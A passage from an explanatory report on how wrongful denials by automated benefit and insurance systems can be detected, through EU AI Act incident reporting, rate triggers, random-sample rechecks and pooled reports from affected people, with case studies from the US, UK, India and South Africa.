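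The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, in the country where the incident occurred. *Article 73* requires the provider to report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death, and two days for an infrastructure disruption or an infringement that affects people in several member states. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights if the report concerns those rights.

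Operators of benefits systems don't have to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. This also delays the reporting duty in Article 73, because that article applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that define them don't take effect until the later date. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly dates the duty for these systems from December 2, 2027, though older systems get more time. The regulation did not postpone Article 73 by name, and an online copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, gives the 2026 date.

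| Annex III system | When the duty applies |
|---|---|
| First on the market on or after December 2, 2027 | Immediately |
| Already on the market, intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Already on the market, other users | Only if its design changes significantly |

A bank that does not change its current scoring model may therefore never have to report a failure. Latvijas Banka still describes the Commission's guidance as a draft, so the "large scale" condition could change before anyone has to apply it.

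### One denial and ten thousand

Suppose a national benefits agency uses a high-risk AI system to decide 200,000 claims a year, and the system wrongly denies 10,000 of them. One of the wrongly denied claimants is a mother who loses €150 a month.

Her denial is an event in that the log records when it happened. But her entry, like DiJuana Davis's, gives nobody at the agency a reason to open her file.

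Whether the system malfunctioned is debatable. The European Commission describes a malfunction as a system's failure to perform as intended or to achieve the performance stated in its technical documentation. If the provider stated there that the system wrongly rejects up to 5% of claims, then 10,000 errors in 200,000 claims are within the stated limit. But the Commission also lists "misclassifications" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, and by that standard the mother's denial qualifies. A provider could defend either reading, but is obliged to act only if the denial qualifies.

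The Commission takes a broader view of causes, which includes indirect ones. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that incorrectly flags someone as unreliable, so that a lender refuses her a loan. But a provider can't establish that the system caused a wrongful refusal until somebody knows that the refusal was wrong. The 15-day limit starts only when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so it may never start for an agency that doesn't recheck its denials.

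The Commission would also exclude incidents that result from unexpected errors by a system's users. That would probably rule out a case like Curtis Amos's, in which a TennCare worker ended his coverage by mistake.

The mother's loss doesn't reach any of the thresholds for severity either. One denial is not a large-scale infringement. The Commission's test for harm to property is whether damage has made a thing unusable and exceeds 5% of its purchase price, which makes no sense for a payment that never arrived. If she became seriously ill because she didn't have the money, the harm to her health could count, but somebody would have to trace it to the denial. Davis's complications might well have met the threshold for harm to health, but a court traced them to the denial only about five years after she lost her cover.

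Taken together, the 10,000 denials are much closer to counting as a serious incident, because they are clearly large-scale. They would still have to infringe an obligation under EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Charter recognises entitlement to social security, but it leaves much of the detail to national law and binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, so an error in a purely national benefit might breach only national law.

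An infringement would be easier to show if the errors fell mainly on one ethnic group, since EU law prohibits many forms of discrimination. All three of the Commission's examples of large-scale infringements involve groups that a system excludes or frequently misidentifies. Errors spread evenly across the population are harder to bring under this provision, even if there are more of them.

The larger difficulty is that nobody sees the 10,000 wrongful denials together. Spread over 250 working days, they come to 40 a day, mixed in with the correct ones. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, but it doesn't specifically require them to recheck denied claims, so the errors may never show up in the data.

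An organisation is least likely to report a system that works as its designers intended. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments instead of denying claims, but it raised the same question of what to call an error. ABC's *Centrelink's debt recovery system lacks transparency and treated some customers unfairly* (2017) reported that one in five people who received debt notices owed nothing. Yet in his 2017 investigation of the scheme, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, agreed with the department that these notices were not "errors", and noted that some people may have received them because they hadn't supplied complete information. He did criticise the 21-day limit for replying, the unclear letters and the lack of testing.

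An official who shared the department's view would have had no malfunction to report, however many such notices the scheme sent. The same applies to any system that treats non-response as proof of ineligibility, because it is following its specification when it cuts off an entitled person who never got the letter.

### Databases that depend on the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident more broadly. Its definition, which the European Commission quotes, covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system, so a system that works as designed can still cause an incident. The harm can also come from a "series of events", so the definition fits 10,000 small denials better than one built around a single failure. The OECD also has a voluntary common reporting framework, which gives governments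 and companies standard headings for describing an incident. The Commission wants reports under the AI Act to match this framework where possible.

The OECD instead gathers cases from the news through its AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023 and described in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025). A commercial service called Event Registry monitors news reports worldwide, and software groups the reports into incidents and classifies the harms. The monitor takes each incident's headline and summary from the source with the most web traffic. About a quarter of its incidents are labelled "future threat", so it records journalists' worries as well as events that have happened.

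The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, relies on people to submit reports and assigns each report to one incident. In August 2024 it held 3,545 news reports on 721 incidents. Ledford warns that, because both trackers rely on news, they may overrepresent some sectors and depend on how reporters frame the evidence. A wrongful denial therefore has to be reported in the news before either tracker can record it.

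The database's entries for two welfare systems show how long that can take. The Australian government automated its debt checks in mid-2016, and the Robodebt entry includes an ABC article from 2017. The database didn't exist until 2020, so it recorded the case more than three years after the automated checks began.

The other entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 189*, concerns an algorithm that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to select claimants for fraud checks and that allegedly singled out disabled people. The entry dates the incident to October 15, 2019, but the earliest of its six reports are from 2021, so the case took at least fourteen months to reach the database. The single date also describes the harm poorly. One report mentions stressful checks followed by months of bureaucracy, which claimants would have gone through at different times.

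In both cases, the people affected had protested before there was anything to record in the database. Welfare recipients had overwhelmed the Australian department with complaints, and a disabled people's group in Manchester had begun legal action. The database is useful for comparing known failures, but people are unlikely to first learn of a failure there. The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because the AI Incident Database groups similar cases involving the same system under the first one reported.

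### How much goes unreported in medicine

Nobody has measured what share of wrongful denials would reach a regulator through incident reports. The best comparison is with drug safety, where researchers can check the number of adverse reactions that doctors and others report against the number that closer surveillance finds. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated this gap. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was still 95% in the hospital studies that looked separately at more serious reactions.

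As with recorded appeals, nobody can calculate the total from the number of reports. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so sixty reports could mean anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 reactions.

Drug agencies can find dangerous drugs from incomplete reports. They can notice that one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug without knowing how many people it has harmed. Incident reports about denials could work the same way if they described a distinctive fault, such as letters going to old addresses.

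The 94% figure doesn't carry over directly to denials. The AI Act legally requires companies to report, while many of the reports in these studies came from doctors who could choose whether to send them. Penalties might make companies report more often than those doctors did. But a doctor who fails to report a reaction has usually met a patient with symptoms, and may be too busy to report it or unsure of the cause. The agency in the earlier example has no comparable sign that something is wrong. Under-reporting of wrongful denials would probably be at least as bad, unless the law also required operators to look for them.

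### Reports triggered by rates

Supporters of incident reporting can reasonably reply that the trigger doesn't have to be an event. A regulator could require a report whenever there is a jump in the share of claims denied or the share of appeals that succeed. The operator already has these figures, and nobody has to recognise any particular denial as wrong.

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month and normally denies 8% of them, or 800. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the monthly count is √(10,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 27. A count more than three standard deviations above the average, or above 881, would rarely happen by chance. If a software update pushed the count to 950, the agency would have to report it at the end of the month, while the affected people were still waiting for their money.

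A jump can have an innocent cause, such as a recession that brings in more applicants who don't qualify, so the report should start an inquiry without presuming fault. More seriously, a system that has been wrong since its first day produces no jump unless someone compares it with whatever it replaced. Medicare Advantage insurers lost more than 80% of appeals every year from 2019 to 2024, according to KFF, and a rule that looked for sudden increases could have missed this. A fixed ceiling, such as a duty to explain any overturn rate above 50%, would have required a report every year, but it would also give insurers another reason to discourage appeals.

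At least one regime, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, does use rates. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious enough to report individually, if the increase could significantly affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. They must also specify in advance how they will detect such an increase. This deals with the problem of many small harms, at least for devices, but it still counts only incidents that somebody has noticed, whereas a denial rate can be calculated from the log alone.

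The AI Act has no such trigger for denials. The European Commission lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction, but an operator can't measure accuracy without knowing which denials were wrong. Even then, a drop is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms. American insurers must now publish denial and overturn rates, but the rule doesn't set a level at which they have to explain themselves.

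The EU could adopt something similar to the device rule without changing the Act's definition of a serious incident. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. The Commission could include denial and overturn rates in that template, although providers will not have to use it.

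## Rechecking a random sample of denials

Auditors can estimate how many of an agency's denials are wrong by picking some at random, working out what each person was entitled to, and counting the mistakes. A jump in the denial rate can warn a regulator that something has changed, but it doesn't show how many denials are wrong.

Appeals and incident reports cover only the denials that somebody has noticed and questioned. A random draw gives every denial the same chance of selection, including those nobody questioned. If reviewers decide each sampled case correctly, the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all denials. Reviewers can also use the unappealed cases in the sample to estimate *w*, the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, which the appeal figures could not supply. They don't have to guess how people who appeal differ from people who don't.

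### How a recheck works

The auditor starts with a list of every denial in some period, such as a month. Most systems label refusals and terminations clearly, but they may file other denials as "withdrawn", "incomplete" or "expired", for example when a claimant gave up halfway through an online form or missed a deadline for sending payslips. If the auditor leaves these out, the recheck will miss people who were denied because of the procedure itself. Cuts to an award also belong on the list.

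The list also has to show decisions as they stood at the time. TennCare backdated DiJuana Davis's coverage, so an auditor working from today's coverage records would see no gap in her insurance and leave her out.

Once the list is complete, a random number generator picks the cases, so no manager can steer the auditor towards tidy ones. Someone then gathers fresh evidence, usually by talking to the person. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this for a sample of the claims it is paying. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) describes how reviewers first compare a claimant's records in different government systems. They then interview her, usually by phone, using a detailed set of questions, and look for differences between her circumstances and those on which the department based her award. A similar call to Davis could have established that she never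 got TennCare's letters.

An official who took no part in the original decision decides each sampled case again without knowing the first result. Otherwise, a reviewer who reads "denied, no reply" at the top of a file may look for reasons to agree. If every case in the pile is a denial, the reviewer will soon work that out, so the auditor can mix in some approved cases. Rechecking those will also turn up wrongful approvals.

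When reviewers find a wrongful denial, the operator should pay what it owes and look for other people affected by the same error. It should also publish the error rate, the number of cases used to calculate it, and the number of people the reviewers couldn't reach.

No one should lose benefits because of a recheck. West Virginia's Office of Inspector General, which reviews the state's food-aid cases, warns that recipients who fail or refuse to cooperate may be denied benefits or sanctioned (West Virginia OIG, 2026). So a check on the agency's accuracy can lead to a new denial when someone doesn't respond.

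### What a few hundred cases can show

Suppose that reviewers recheck *n* denials and find that a share *p* of them are wrong. If the sample is a small part of all the denials, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If auditors recheck 400 randomly chosen denials and find 32 errors, the sample's error rate is 8% and the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/400), or about 2.7 percentage points. The true rate among all denials is probably between 5.3% and 10.7%. If auditors repeated the sampling and rechecking many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true rate.

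The formula doesn't include the total number of denials, so a sample of 400 is almost as precise for an agency that issues two million denials as for one that issues 20,000. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an auditor who wants to halve the margin has to recheck four times as many cases.

The margin-of-error formula doesn't work when reviewers find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The auditor can instead find the highest error rate at which a sample with no errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If a share *p* of all denials are wrong, the chance that 300 random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The upper 95% limit is therefore about 1%, which can also be estimated by dividing three by the number of cases. An agency with 200,000 denials a year could find no errors in a sample of 300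 and still wrongly deny up to about 2,000 people.

| Cases rechecked | Margin if 8% are wrong | Upper limit if none are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | ±5.3 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | ±3.8 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | ±2.7 points | 0.7% |
| 1,600 | ±1.3 points | 0.2% |

A sample this size measures the overall error rate well and finds common causes, but it can easily miss a rare defect. If one software fault causes 0.2% of denials, a sample of 400 has a 45% chance of containing no case of it. The fault that merged Davis's household with another family's could be this rare. One observant person's complaint may expose it sooner than sampling would.

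A simple random sample may include too few people from a small group to show how the system treats them. If 2,000 of 100,000 denials went to homeless applicants, a sample of 400 would include only about eight of them. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the list into groups and draws separately from each. Suppose she draws 200 homeless applicants and 200 others, and finds that 60 of the homeless applicants (30%) and 14 of the others (7%) were wrongly denied. The margin of error for the homeless group is about six percentage points, so the system clearly treats them worse.

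She can't simply add the two groups together, because that would give 74 errors in 400, or 18.5%, when homeless people make up half the sample but only 2% of the denials. She has to weight each group by its real size:

0.98 × 7% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 7.5%.

Stratifying the sample in this way makes the overall figure less precise, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample of 400. The DWP stratifies its Housing Benefit sample this way, by area and by four client groups based on the claimant's age and whether they receive certain other benefits.

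### One week of Medicare Advantage denials

An audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) best shows what rechecking a random sample can add to appeal data. The office's April 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, covers denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. According to Policy & Medicine, the auditors drew a stratified random sample of 250 refusals to authorise care in advance and 250 refusals to pay for care already given; coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in a subset.

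ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that 33 of the 247 prior-authorisation denials that remained in the analysis met Medicare's coverage rules. That is 13%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points by the formula for a simple random sample. Of the payment denials, 18% met the rules. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives the auditors' projections of 1,631 wrongful prior-authorisation denials out of nearly 12,300 in that week, or close to 85,000 a year if every week were the same.

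Advisory Board (2022) reports that the insurers had reversed only about 3% of the prior-authorisation denials. Even if the auditors judged every reversed denial wrong, about three-quarters of the errors would have remained, and nobody outside the insurers would have known.

KFF reports that in the same year, 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Based on those figures alone, anywhere from about 6% to 99% of all denials could have been wrong. The audit narrowed that range to roughly 9% to 18% with a sample of fewer than 250 cases.

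Combining the two sources also gives a rough indication of whether people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which appeal data alone can't show. If 13.4% of all denials were wrong and appeals had already corrected 6%, the remaining 7.4% came from the 92.5% of denials that nobody appealed. That makes *w*, the error rate among unappealed denials, about 8%, a tenth of the overturn rate. People with strong cases do seem to appeal more often, but an insurer that assumed every unappealed denial was correct would still be wrong about one in twelve of them.

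This calculation is approximate because KFF's figures cover all insurers for a whole year, while the audit covers 15 of them for a week. The standards also differ. A patient can win an appeal by sending documents that were missing from the original request, but the auditors checked whether the original request met the rules.

Random samples also show why the errors happened. HHS OIG (2022) lists three main causes. Some insurers applied clinical criteria that were stricter than Medicare's rules. Others asked for more documents when the records on file already showed that the patient needed the care. The third cause was mistakes in manual review and in the insurers' systems. Manual reviewers caused most of the wrongful payment denials, and an auditor who looked only at the software would have missed those.

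The insurers' trade association, AHIP, called the report misleading and pointed out that plans had approved 95% of prior-authorisation requests in 2018. That figure is compatible with the auditors' 13%. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about seven requests in every thousand. That rate is a fair way to judge an insurer's work as a whole, but the 13% is more relevant to a patient who has been denied and wants to know the chance that the denial is a mistake.

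The error rate also depends on the rule auditors use to judge denials. The inspector general's office conceded that Medicare's guidance at the time was not detailed enough to settle whether insurers could add their own clinical criteria to the coverage rules. Its reviewers counted denials based on such criteria as wrong when the request met Medicare's own rules. An insurer that read the guidance differently would find a lower error rate in the same files. A larger sample would not resolve this disagreement, so auditors should publish the rule they applied and report the disputed cases separately.

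### Food aid and Medicaid

American states already recheck denials every month in SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. Reviewers draw separate samples of "active" cases (households receiving aid) and "negative" cases (households the state refused, suspended or cut off). In May 2026, West Virginia's reviewers completed 75 active and 51 negative cases.

The two samples produce two error rates, and the one for active cases, the payment error rate, gets nearly all the attention. It measures how accurately states decide who is eligible and how much they should receive, and it includes both overpayments and underpayments. USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, announced a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, well above the 6% threshold Congress set. States can owe federal penalties for high rates, though Iowa HHS's *Iowa's SNAP error rate below 6* (2026) reports that Iowa will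 owe none in fiscal year 2028. FOX 5 NY's *USDA* describes an older procedure under which a state held liable can pay at once, or invest half the sum in fixing its errors and risk owing the other half if it does badly again.

A family that the state wrongly cuts off is no longer an active case, so the payment error rate doesn't include the mistake. The mistake can count only towards the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which is based on negative cases. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* lists payment accuracy, CAPER and speed as the three areas on which the federal government evaluates the state, but the penalties depend on the payment error rate.

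This gives states an incentive to close doubtful cases rather than pay them. Suppose a caseworker isn't sure of a household's income. If she pays and the amount turns out to be wrong, the mistake may raise the payment error rate, which can cost her state money. If she asks for more payslips and closes the case when they don't arrive, a mistake can affect only CAPER. Caseworkers may not respond to this incentive, but plotting both rates for each state over time could show signs that they do. If a state's payment error rate fell while its CAPER rose, that would be a reason to look into its closures.

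The Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER) counts procedural errors, such as a defective notice, as well as wrong outcomes, so it is not quite a rate of wrongful denials. If a household whose income is too high to qualify gets a defective denial notice, the case counts as an error even though the denial itself was correct. States would need to publish the cases with wrong outcomes separately before outsiders could use the figure to estimate how many entitled families lost food aid.

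Medicaid has a similar check. Federal regulations (eCFR) require each state to review at least 200 negative cases (denials or terminations) from Medicaid and 200 from CHIP, the related programme for children. Reviewers must determine whether each decision was correct and identify faults in processing. CMS, which runs the scheme, says the cases are drawn at random, with equal numbers of active and negative cases.

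A sample of 200 is big enough to show that a state has a serious problem. With 16 errors, the rate would be 8%, give or take 3.8 percentage points. But the sample is too small to compare counties, or to compare people denied for not answering a letter with people denied as financially ineligible. The rules also require stronger follow-up on wrongful payments than on wrongful denials. A state whose rate of improper payments due to eligibility errors exceeds 3% in two consecutive measurement cycles must follow CMS's direction on its reviews of active cases. That provision doesn't cover reviews of negative cases.

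### The claims that British statisticians never sample

The DWP runs one of the most thorough programmes of this kind. For its 2026 statistics, a specialist team reviewed 13,043 randomly chosen claims across six benefits. But the team samples only claims in payment, which excludes anyone the department refused or cut off. The only kind of denial the sample can reveal is therefore an award that is too small.

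If a payment stops between the draw and the interview, the reviewers abandon the case and usually replace it with another, so the sample misses some terminations. In the latest round, they abandoned 483 cases because the benefit had ceased or the DWP had suspended it. The DWP says these people were no longer entitled or had moved to another benefit. That is probably true of most of them, but a wrongful termination would look the same, and the reviewers would have been well placed to spot it.

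The sample also excludes claims that are open but pay nothing, which averaged 8.3% of all Universal Credit claims in the year to August 2025. To test the effect of excluding them, the DWP assumed that these claimants miss out at twice the usual rate, and estimated the effect at 0.3% of spending on the benefit. But the usual rate comes from people who already receive some payment. Someone whose award a system has wrongly set at zero is missing all of it, so the actual rate for the excluded claims could be more than twice the usual one.

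DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that claimants could have received another £3.7 billion in the year to March 2026, or 1.2% of benefit spending, if they had reported their circumstances accurately. The shortfall affects about 10% of Universal Credit claims and 20% of Disability Living Allowance claims, where the people affected needed more help than the department knew.

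Until a few years ago, the department counted these sums as underpayments due to claimant error. It stopped because it reads benefit law as giving people no right to a higher amount until they have supplied the correct information. The department had changed its view of who is responsible for a missing fact, while the reviewers' findings about claimants' lives stayed the same. On the new view, the £3.7 billion contains no wrongful denials. Underpayments due to officials' mistakes remain in the fraud and error statistics, but those statistics rely on the same reviews and so miss the same people.

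### Deleted ration cards in Jharkhand

In the Indian state of Jharkhand, researchers traced people whose ration cards the government had already cancelled. A ration card entitles a household to subsidised grain. In 2017 the state cancelled cards whose holders had not linked them to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and later listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" as an achievement. Official counts of the cancelled cards ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

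Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied this and related reforms in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. They had drawn their sample of cardholders before the cancellations, so they could look for households whose cards had been cancelled. A sample drawn afterwards from the current list would have missed those households.

*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critique by the economist Drèze and several colleagues, reports that the survey found most of the cancelled cards belonged to real people, who tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than other cardholders. Nobody had told them that their cards had been cancelled. One cancelled card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

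Finding a living family disproves the claim that its card was fake, but the family may still not have qualified. Drèze and his colleagues accept this but argue that ineligible families would have been a small minority, because most households in rural Jharkhand qualify and the cancellations had little to do with eligibility. That seems reasonable, though a strict recheck would have tested each household against the eligibility rules.

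Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms as a whole. The two groups disagree about whether the reforms brought any benefit. Muralidharan and colleagues report that corruption fell. Drèze and his co-authors reply that it fell only with a later change to grain deliveries, and that the state abandoned this change within four months. Neither group disputes that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real people.

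Officials in Jharkhand are still deleting the names of ration cardholders. *Names of 50 000 ‘silent’ ration card holders deleted* (The Week, 2025) reports that officials in the district of East Singhbhum listed 164,237 "silent" cardholders, who had not used their cards for at least six months. By August 2025 they had deleted 50,323 of them and found 576 eligible, and were still checking the rest. Many of these people may have died, moved away or stopped qualifying. But a widow may also get no grain because the scanner rejects her worn fingerprints, and her card would then look silent.

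The district could estimate how common such cases are without repeating the whole drive by sending independent interviewers to 300 households drawn at random from the 50,323. If the interviewers found no entitled households, officials could say with 95% confidence that they had wrongly deleted no more than about 500 households. If the interviewers found 30, the estimate would be about 5,000.

### Cost, faulty files and people on no list

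Agencies may object that rechecks take skilled staff away from people who are waiting for a first decision. If each case takes five hours, including several attempts to phone, 400 cases take 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. A national agency can easily spare that, and the time needed hardly rises with the number of claims. The DWP's 13,043 reviews cover only about 0.05% of the claims in payment for the benefits it measured.

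The objection is stronger for small programmes, because they need to recheck almost as many cases as large ones to get the same precision. The DWP has never reviewed some of its smaller benefits, which together make up about 2% of its spending, because it doesn't consider a review cost-effective. The operator of a small programme could recheck 100 denials a year and combine the results from four years, although a fault that began in the last year would then be hard to see.

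More seriously, reviewers may rely on the same faulty file as the original decision. Davis's file showed several letters and no reply, so a reviewer who read only the file would have confirmed the termination. Reviewing a thousand more files this way would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. If file reviews catch only half of all wrongful denials, an observed rate of 8% means a true rate of 16%, and the 2.7-point margin doesn't account for that difference. File reviews do find some errors, as the Medicare auditors did in the insurers' own records, but a rate based on files alone is best treated as a minimum. An auditor can estimate how many wrongful denials file reviews miss by interviewing the people in a random part of the sample.

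Some people don't answer when reviewers try to interview them. Suppose reviewers draw 400 denials, reach 340 people and find 27 wrongful denials among them, or about 8%. The true rate in the sample would be 6.8% if the other 60 were all correctly denied, and 21.8% if they were all wrongly denied. That range is much wider than the margin of error, and people with out-of-date addresses are likely to be harder to reach and more often wrongly denied. When West Virginia reviewed 75 active SNAP cases in May 2026, nine of the reviews were incomplete because the recipient or a third party did not cooperate, even though those households were still receiving aid. Reviewers do better to follow up a small sample with phone calls, visits and other agencies' records than to draw a large one and send each person a letter.

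There are also questions that neither a file nor an interview can answer, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan.

Finally, a recheck of denials misses people who never applied. Sometimes the operator can sample from a wider list. A hospital that uses software to choose patients for extra care can sample from all the patients the software didn't choose, and ask doctors which of them met the programme's criteria. For a welfare benefit, there may be no such list. The DWP publishes separate estimates of how many people fail to claim income-related benefits, but if someone didn't apply because a website told her she wouldn't qualify, there is no denial for an auditor to recheck.

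## Reports from the people affected

People who gave up before applying won't be on any list of denials, but they can report what happened. Many advocates and some researchers want more places to make these reports, run by someone other than the agency that turned people away.

People who are denied often know facts that aren't in the file. DiJuana Davis knew she hadn't received any letters. If a South African woman borrows R700 from a cousin, she knows it is a loan, but her bank records only a deposit. *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) argues that automated checks without human review misjudge people who live on informal income.

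These accounts become more useful when someone puts them together. A woman who reads that her application failed may assume she made a mistake on the form. If forty other people describe the same refusal, she has reason to suspect the system. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, point out that people may not know whether a system treated them wrongly until they can compare experiences with others. An agency could make this comparison using its own appeals, but it may not want to find a fault, and it chooses the questions on its forms.

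### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people aged 18 to 59 whose monthly income is R624 or less. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala describes two automated checks. The first looks for the applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. These databases are often out of date, so the system can refuse someone because of a job she has already lost. The second adds up the money paid into her bank account that month, and the system refuses her if the total is above R624, whatever the money was for. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t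 rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money received for someone else.

In March 2023, 14 million people applied and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) approved 8.3 million of them. Many of the other 5.7 million may have earned too much, so that figure isn't a count of wrongful denials. The government has estimated that 18.3 million people qualify. If that is right, at least four million eligible people didn't apply.

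The best-known estimate of the error rate comes from a 2021 report involving SALDRU, a South African research unit. Officials told the researchers that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Since South Africans often gain and lose jobs, the researchers inferred that the system was falsely rejecting 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The estimate did not involve rechecking any cases, and it predates the 2022 rules.

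GroundUp's *R350 grant* cites a statement by SASSA that more than a million appeals against refusals failed each month because of the means test. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners put the rejection rate for appeals at 99%. An overturn rate of 1% is weak evidence that the original decisions were correct, because the rules barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal. For example, an applicant couldn't prove that a deposit was a loan if she hadn't said so when she applied.

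In July 2023, two organisations sued the government: #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities around the right to social security, and the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank. They filed 79 supporting affidavits from people affected by the rules, according to the institute. Amogelang Monene, a member of #PayTheGrants, had received the grant since 2022 but lost it in 2023, Fin24 (2024) reports. Other people described being shut out because they had no smartphone.

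The campaigners didn't choose these 79 people at random, so nobody can calculate an error rate from their affidavits. But the affidavits showed how the errors happened. Twala accepted the accounts of database errors, which the government didn't contradict. Evidence of the problem's scale came from official figures, including the government's admission that it had budgeted for only 10.5 million of the 18.3 million people who qualified.

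In January 2025, Twala agreed that the government needed safeguards against fraud, but held that the online-only rule and both automated checks were unconstitutional. He also held that people must be able to submit new evidence on appeal, and that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments. He found that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money, which the government denied. Both sides accepted that 10% to 15% of approved applicants weren't paid each month, and a count of refusals would miss these people too.

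Some refusals, such as those based on a job that had ended, were wrongful under any reading of the rules. Whether refusing someone because of a loan was wrongful depends on what "income" means, and the government has appealed against Twala's ruling.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the state admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. He warned that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", since the system has about 15 million people in it. The Treasury said that expanding the grant as the campaigners wanted could cost up to R139 billion a year. This estimate concerns affordability and doesn't show that any particular refusal was correct.

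Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not ruled by November 25. About eight million people receive the SRD grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

### How many reports make a pattern

A campaign can spend months collecting affidavits. Dai and colleagues propose a database that could flag groups of people whom a system harms more often than others, while reports are still coming in.

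The database's administrator first lists the groups and works out what share of everyone who dealt with the system belongs to each one. Call this share *p*₀, and call the group's long-run share of reports *p*. For each group, the administrator tests two hypotheses:

- H₀: *p* ≤ β*p*₀
- H₁: *p* > β*p*₀

The number β sets how over-represented a group must be to count as a concern. If rural people make up 20% of applicants and β is 1.5, the test looks for evidence that they send more than 30% of the reports.

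The administrator will want to check after every report. With an ordinary statistical test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

The version that Dai and colleagues favour works like a series of bets against H₀. Each group has a score that starts at 1. After every report, the software multiplies the score by

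1 + λ(*x* − β*p*₀),

where *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1, and the software adjusts it using earlier reports. If H₀ is true, the score doesn't grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to get very high. The chance that it ever reaches 200, for example, is at most 1 in 200. To keep the chance of any false alarm below α across *k* groups, the software flags a group only when its score passes *k*/α.

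Suppose there are ten groups, α is 5% and, for simplicity, λ is fixed at 1. The score then has to pass 10/0.05 = 200. Each report from a rural applicant multiplies the rural score by 1.7, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.7. If half the reports are rural, each pair of reports multiplies the score by 1.7 × 0.7 = 1.19 on average, and it passes 200 after about 60 reports. If only 20% are rural, every five reports multiply the score by about 0.41, and it shrinks towards zero.

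Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler test that counts each group's reports. After *t* reports, it flags a group if the count is above

β*p*₀*t* + *C*√(2.07*t* ln(*k*(2 + log₂*t*)²/α)).

The first term is the most reports we would expect from the group if H₀ were true, and the second allows for chance and repeated checking. With *C* = ½, the limit on false alarms holds for any number of reports, but the test would need about 125 reports in the rural example. A smaller *C* makes the test faster, but the limit holds only approximately, and only once there are many reports.

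A group may send many reports because the system harms it more often or because its members are more willing to report. Let RR be the group's rate of wrongful denial divided by the average rate, and let *c* be its number of reports per wrongful denial, also divided by the average. Then

*p*/*p*₀ = RR × *c*.

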